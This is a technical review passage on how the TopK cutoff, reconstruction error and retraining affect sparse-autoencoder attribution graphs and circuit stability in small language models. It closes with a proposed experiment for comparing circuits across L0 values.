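The features added by a small increase in $k$ are usually weak. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied public TopK SAEs for two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, with 16 or 32 active features per token. The score at the cutoff was 6–15% of the highest score on the same token. A feature from below the cutoff would therefore add small edges unless its dot products were unusually large. On the prompt itself, the main nodes should stay the same after a small change in $k$. Features near the cutoff cause more problems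 when a researcher intervenes on the model.

### How a small shift swaps two features

Before selection, the encoder gives every feature a score $p_j$, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest positive ones. Li defines a feature's *margin* as the distance its score must move, with all other scores held still, before its selection changes:

$$M_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1},\,0) & \text{if the feature is active} \\ p_j - \max(\theta_k,\,0) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

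Here $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th highest score. Active features have positive margins and inactive ones have negative margins.

Suppose that $k = 3$ and that an intervention at an earlier layer slightly shifts the scores of five features:

| Feature | Score before | Margin | Score after | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| B | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
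| C | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| D | 2.0 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| E | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

No score changes by more than 0.1, but C and D swap places, and their activations change by 2.1 each. These two changes make up 99.9% of the squared change in activations.

An attribution graph misses this swap because it keeps the original selection. It would predict that A and C each fall by 0.1 and that D stays at zero. The error of that prediction is 98% as large as the true change, so the prediction is barely better than predicting no change.

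Li found that such swaps are common. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering one layer and the next, zeroing a single feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. Reducing a feature by 10% did so in 19–25%. When zeroing a feature changed the selection, the features that entered or left accounted on average for 73–84% of the squared change in activations.

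The jump at the cutoff causes this. In a pair of plain ReLU SAEs, 69% of interventions moved some feature across zero, but those features accounted for only 5% of the squared change, because a ReLU feature grows gradually from zero. JumpReLU features jump when they cross their thresholds, so they could behave more like TopK features, but Li did not test any.

### Selecting the features again

Li proposes a *margin graph*, which adds the predicted changes to all the scores, including those of inactive features, and then applies the TopK rule again. It would predict the swap in the example exactly, and it is exact whenever the part of the model between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention.

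After one feature was zeroed, selecting the features again reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121 on the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4. Errors are measured relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change would score 1. Most of the improvement disappeared when Li compared the new scores with the old cutoff instead of making the features compete with one another again.

The advantage depends on the size of the intervention. When a feature lost only 10% of its activation, both graphs had errors of 2% or less. When Li zeroed all 16 active features at once, the margin graph did slightly worse than the ordinary graph (0.670 against 0.631), because the model's response was too far from linear. Researchers who want only the new activations can simply run the layer again. On a data-centre GPU, this took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 for the margin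 graph.

At the same two layers of Pythia-70M, zeroing a feature changed the selection in 84% of cases for SAEs with 16 active features out of 32,768, and in 92% for SAEs with 32 out of 16,384. These experiments do not isolate the effect of $k$, because the two sets of SAEs also differed in width and training. A higher $k$ might make swaps more frequent but smaller, because it lowers the cutoff into a more crowded part of the ranking.

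### Why better activations gave worse outputs

Li then tested whether the margin graph's better predictions of activations also gave better predictions of the model's output. The prompts were phrases like "The doctor near the cabinets", after which the verb should agree with "doctor". Li changed one feature at layer 3, inserted the predicted layer 4 activations into the model and measured the model's preference for the correct verb form. The margin graph's predictions of the change in this preference had an average error of 0.285, almost twice the ordinary graph's 0.146. Predicting no change would have given an average error of 0.237.

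The cause is the reconstruction error, which Li held at its original value. In the example above, suppose that each feature reads and writes along its own axis. Before the intervention, the feature nodes supply C's part of the activation vector and the error supplies D's part. Afterwards they should trade places, but the error stays fixed:

| | Part along C | Part along D |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before | 2.1 | 2.0 |
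| Original model, after | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary graph's activations plus the old error | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct activations plus the old error | 0 | 4.1 |

With the correct activations, the vector contains D twice and omits C. The ordinary graph shows the wrong set of active features but represents the vector almost correctly.

Li's measurements fit this explanation. In the public TopK pairs, features entering and leaving the selection typically wrote a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's whole activation change, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Even the exact activations, combined with the old error, gave an average output error of 0.269. The test covered only one task and one pair of SAEs, but the same double counting should occur whenever a replacement model reselects its features while its error nodes stay fixed.

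Fixed errors also make predictions across more than one layer less accurate. When Li predicted the features two layers later from the predicted change in the middle layer's features, the error was 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Passing the whole predicted change in the residual stream through both layers reduced the error to 0.053. Transcoder graphs should lose less accuracy, because a transcoder rebuilds only the MLP output and a feature's contribution can still reach later layers directly through the residual stream.

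The identity of nodes near the cutoff therefore matters less than it seems to someone reading a circuit. C and D contributed to the vector both before and after the swap, which changed only the division between features and error. Researchers could publish each node's margin next to its label to show which nodes are most likely to drop out after a small change.

### Circuits from different training runs

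Retraining an SAE changes its features, even at the same $k$. Li trained six pairs of SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M from different random starts. Each SAE had 16,384 features and $k = 32$. Li then tried to reproduce the graph from one run using the features of another. A score of 1 means all the edge weights match, and predicting no edges scores 0.

| Edges to reproduce | Features used from the other run | Score |
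|---|---|---|
| All | All, matched one to one | 0.22 |
| All | All, in combinations | 0.57 |
| Between active features | All, in combinations | 0.85 |
| Between active features | Only the active ones, in combinations | 0.47 |

Combinations of features work much better than single matches, so both runs seem to contain much of the same structure but divide it differently among their features. The fall from 0.85 to 0.47 comes from the cutoff, because some features needed to rebuild the first run's graph exist in the second run but are inactive on that token. When two SAEs started from the same weights and differed only in the order of their training data, the last score was still only 0.51.

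Adding back the tenth of the inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Li concludes that the missing part is in features just below the cutoff. But that tenth is about 1,600 features, fifty times the number that are active, and many of them would remain inactive even if $k$ doubled. The result therefore does not show that a modest increase in $k$ would make the two graphs agree.

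Lim, Dasari and Flint (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that six simple statistics from a single training run can predict which TopK features will recur in another. Crowding was the best predictor, with features that had many similar neighbours more likely to recur than isolated ones. This complicates using high decoder similarity as a sign that L0 is too low, because the crowded features that raise similarity may also be the most reproducible.

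Stable features are also more useful for tracing circuits across layers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 21 SAEs at each layer of GPT-2, each with 64 active features. Stable features became more common in later layers and were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. A path of stable features is therefore more likely to reappear after retraining, although the edges between the features may differ even when their directions match.

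Agreement between runs also varies with dictionary size and training length. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature SAE five times and matched 93.3% of the features between runs, compared with about 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported for large SAEs. In Li's SAEs, the share of features with a near-identical counterpart in another run rose with training, reaching about 20% at layer 3 after 200 million activations.

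*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) suggests that features in early layers are the most stable when the dictionary's width changes. In early layers, more than 80% of a small dictionary's features reappeared almost unchanged in a larger one, but only 55–65% did so in deeper layers. The average similarity in deeper layers was still about 0.90, so many of the remaining features had shifted slightly rather than disappeared. These results come from a model of molecules, and language models may differ.

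### Circuits from different examples of a task

A circuit can also change from one prompt to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in Gemma 2 2B on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and choosing the right name to complete a sentence. They used SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer and an L0 near 100. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the features whose activation differed between the prompt and an altered version of it, then kept the top 10% by estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the features kept in at least half of the examples.

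| | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a task's circuit | 226 | 2,242 |
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 17.3% | 9.4% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 28.3% | 29.7% |

The last row gives *specificity* as a percentage of the model's original accuracy. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits but used a tenth as many units. Most of the units that mattered on one example, however, mattered on fewer than half of the others. Much of the features' advantage in consistency came from addition, where 41% of an average example's circuit was in the shared set. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were far more consistent, at 91–100%, but not specific at all.

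Li and Subramani also measured *necessity*, the extra accuracy lost when they removed a circuit instead of a random set of the same size. It was 57–75% of the original accuracy on four tasks and close to zero on the other two. In the name task, removing the 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. The shared features seem to represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary with the example. A circuit that keeps only recurring features can therefore leave out the features that produce the answer.

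The cutoff could cause some of the variation between examples, if a feature scores just above its threshold on one prompt and just below it on the next. Li and Subramani kept L0 near 100, so their results do not show how much a higher L0 would help. They did test SAEs with about 65,000 features per layer on three tasks. Consistency stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition, so width alone does not seem to explain the variation.

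The SAEs also left a lot unexplained on these prompts, with an error of 6% in the first layer and 53% in layer 22. Li and Subramani held this error fixed while removing features, so the error may still have contained parts of a task's computation. Shi and colleagues raise a similar concern about earlier work on feature circuits, in which removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

### How many connections matter

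The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of active features. If two TopK dictionaries each have $k$ active features on a token, there are at most $k^2$ connections between them, so doubling $k$ from 16 to 32 raises the maximum from 256 to 1,024. Whether this makes a circuit harder to follow depends on how many of the connections matter.

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures this. It ranks the connections between the features of two SAEs by their estimated importance, keeps only the top $n$, and records the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the reduced version. It repeats this for many values of $n$, and the score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against $n$. A low score means a few connections are enough to preserve the predictions.

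They applied it mainly to a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. *Jacobian SAEs*, whose training penalises strong connections, improved on ordinary TopK SAEs by 8.5% across MLP layers overall, but did worse in the first and last layers. *Staircase SAEs*, in which each layer can reuse the features of all earlier layers, improved the score by about 60% when Fillingham and colleagues divided it by the number of possible connections.

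Dividing the area under the curve by the number of possible connections may make Staircase SAEs look better than they are. If one SAE has $2n$ features and the next has $3n$, they have $6n^2$ possible connections, compared with $n^2$ for two ordinary SAEs of width $n$. The same area then gives a relative score six times lower. Without the division, Staircase SAEs beat TopK across the MLP block of the first layer but did worse in the other three layers. Fillingham and colleagues warn that adding inactive features can inflate relative sparsity, while the undivided score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries.

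The same test could compare dictionaries trained at different values of $k$. It would show whether the extra features add many important connections or mostly ones that a researcher can prune. But the score also includes the effect of reconstruction error on the predictions, so a higher $k$ could improve the score without making the connections sparser.

### Tracing one prompt at several values of L0

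The most direct way to see how L0 changes a circuit would be to trace the same prompts at several L0 values, with everything else fixed, and compare the resulting features and edges. No published study seems to do this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* comes closest, plotting replacement scores against L0 for 30 prompts. But it covers only scores, as does the comparison of training methods by Zhuo and colleagues, and two graphs can have the same score while containing different features.

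A good experiment would need three comparisons:

1. **One dictionary at several values of $k$.** This shows which nodes enter or leave when only the cutoff moves. Gao and colleagues' extra loss term, which trains a dictionary to work with more active features than usual, would allow a wider range of $k$.
2. **Dictionaries retrained at each $k$,** with the same width, starting weights and order of training data. This adds the effect of learning different features.
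3. **Dictionaries retrained at one $k$ from different random starts.** This gives a baseline, because Li's results show that two graphs can differ greatly even when $k$ is the same.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 already includes transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, some with an L0 near 50 and others near 150, so a first comparison would need little new training. But it would need the baseline from different random starts to show how much of the difference between the transcoders' graphs came from L0.

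The settings for building the graphs would have to stay the same too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, prunes with the same thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues, but first limits each graph to its 7,500 most influential features. With 360 active features per token, any prompt longer than 20 tokens exceeds that limit. The limit could remove features from the denser graphs but not the sparser ones, hiding part of the difference the experiment is meant to measure.

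To compare graphs from different dictionaries, researchers should match combinations of features, because one-to-one matching would exaggerate the differences. They should then intervene on the original model wherever the graphs disagree. If a step appears only at the higher L0 and suppressing it changes the model's answer as the graph predicts, the sparser graph omits something the model uses. If suppressing it has no effect, the extra nodes may lengthen the graph without explaining more.
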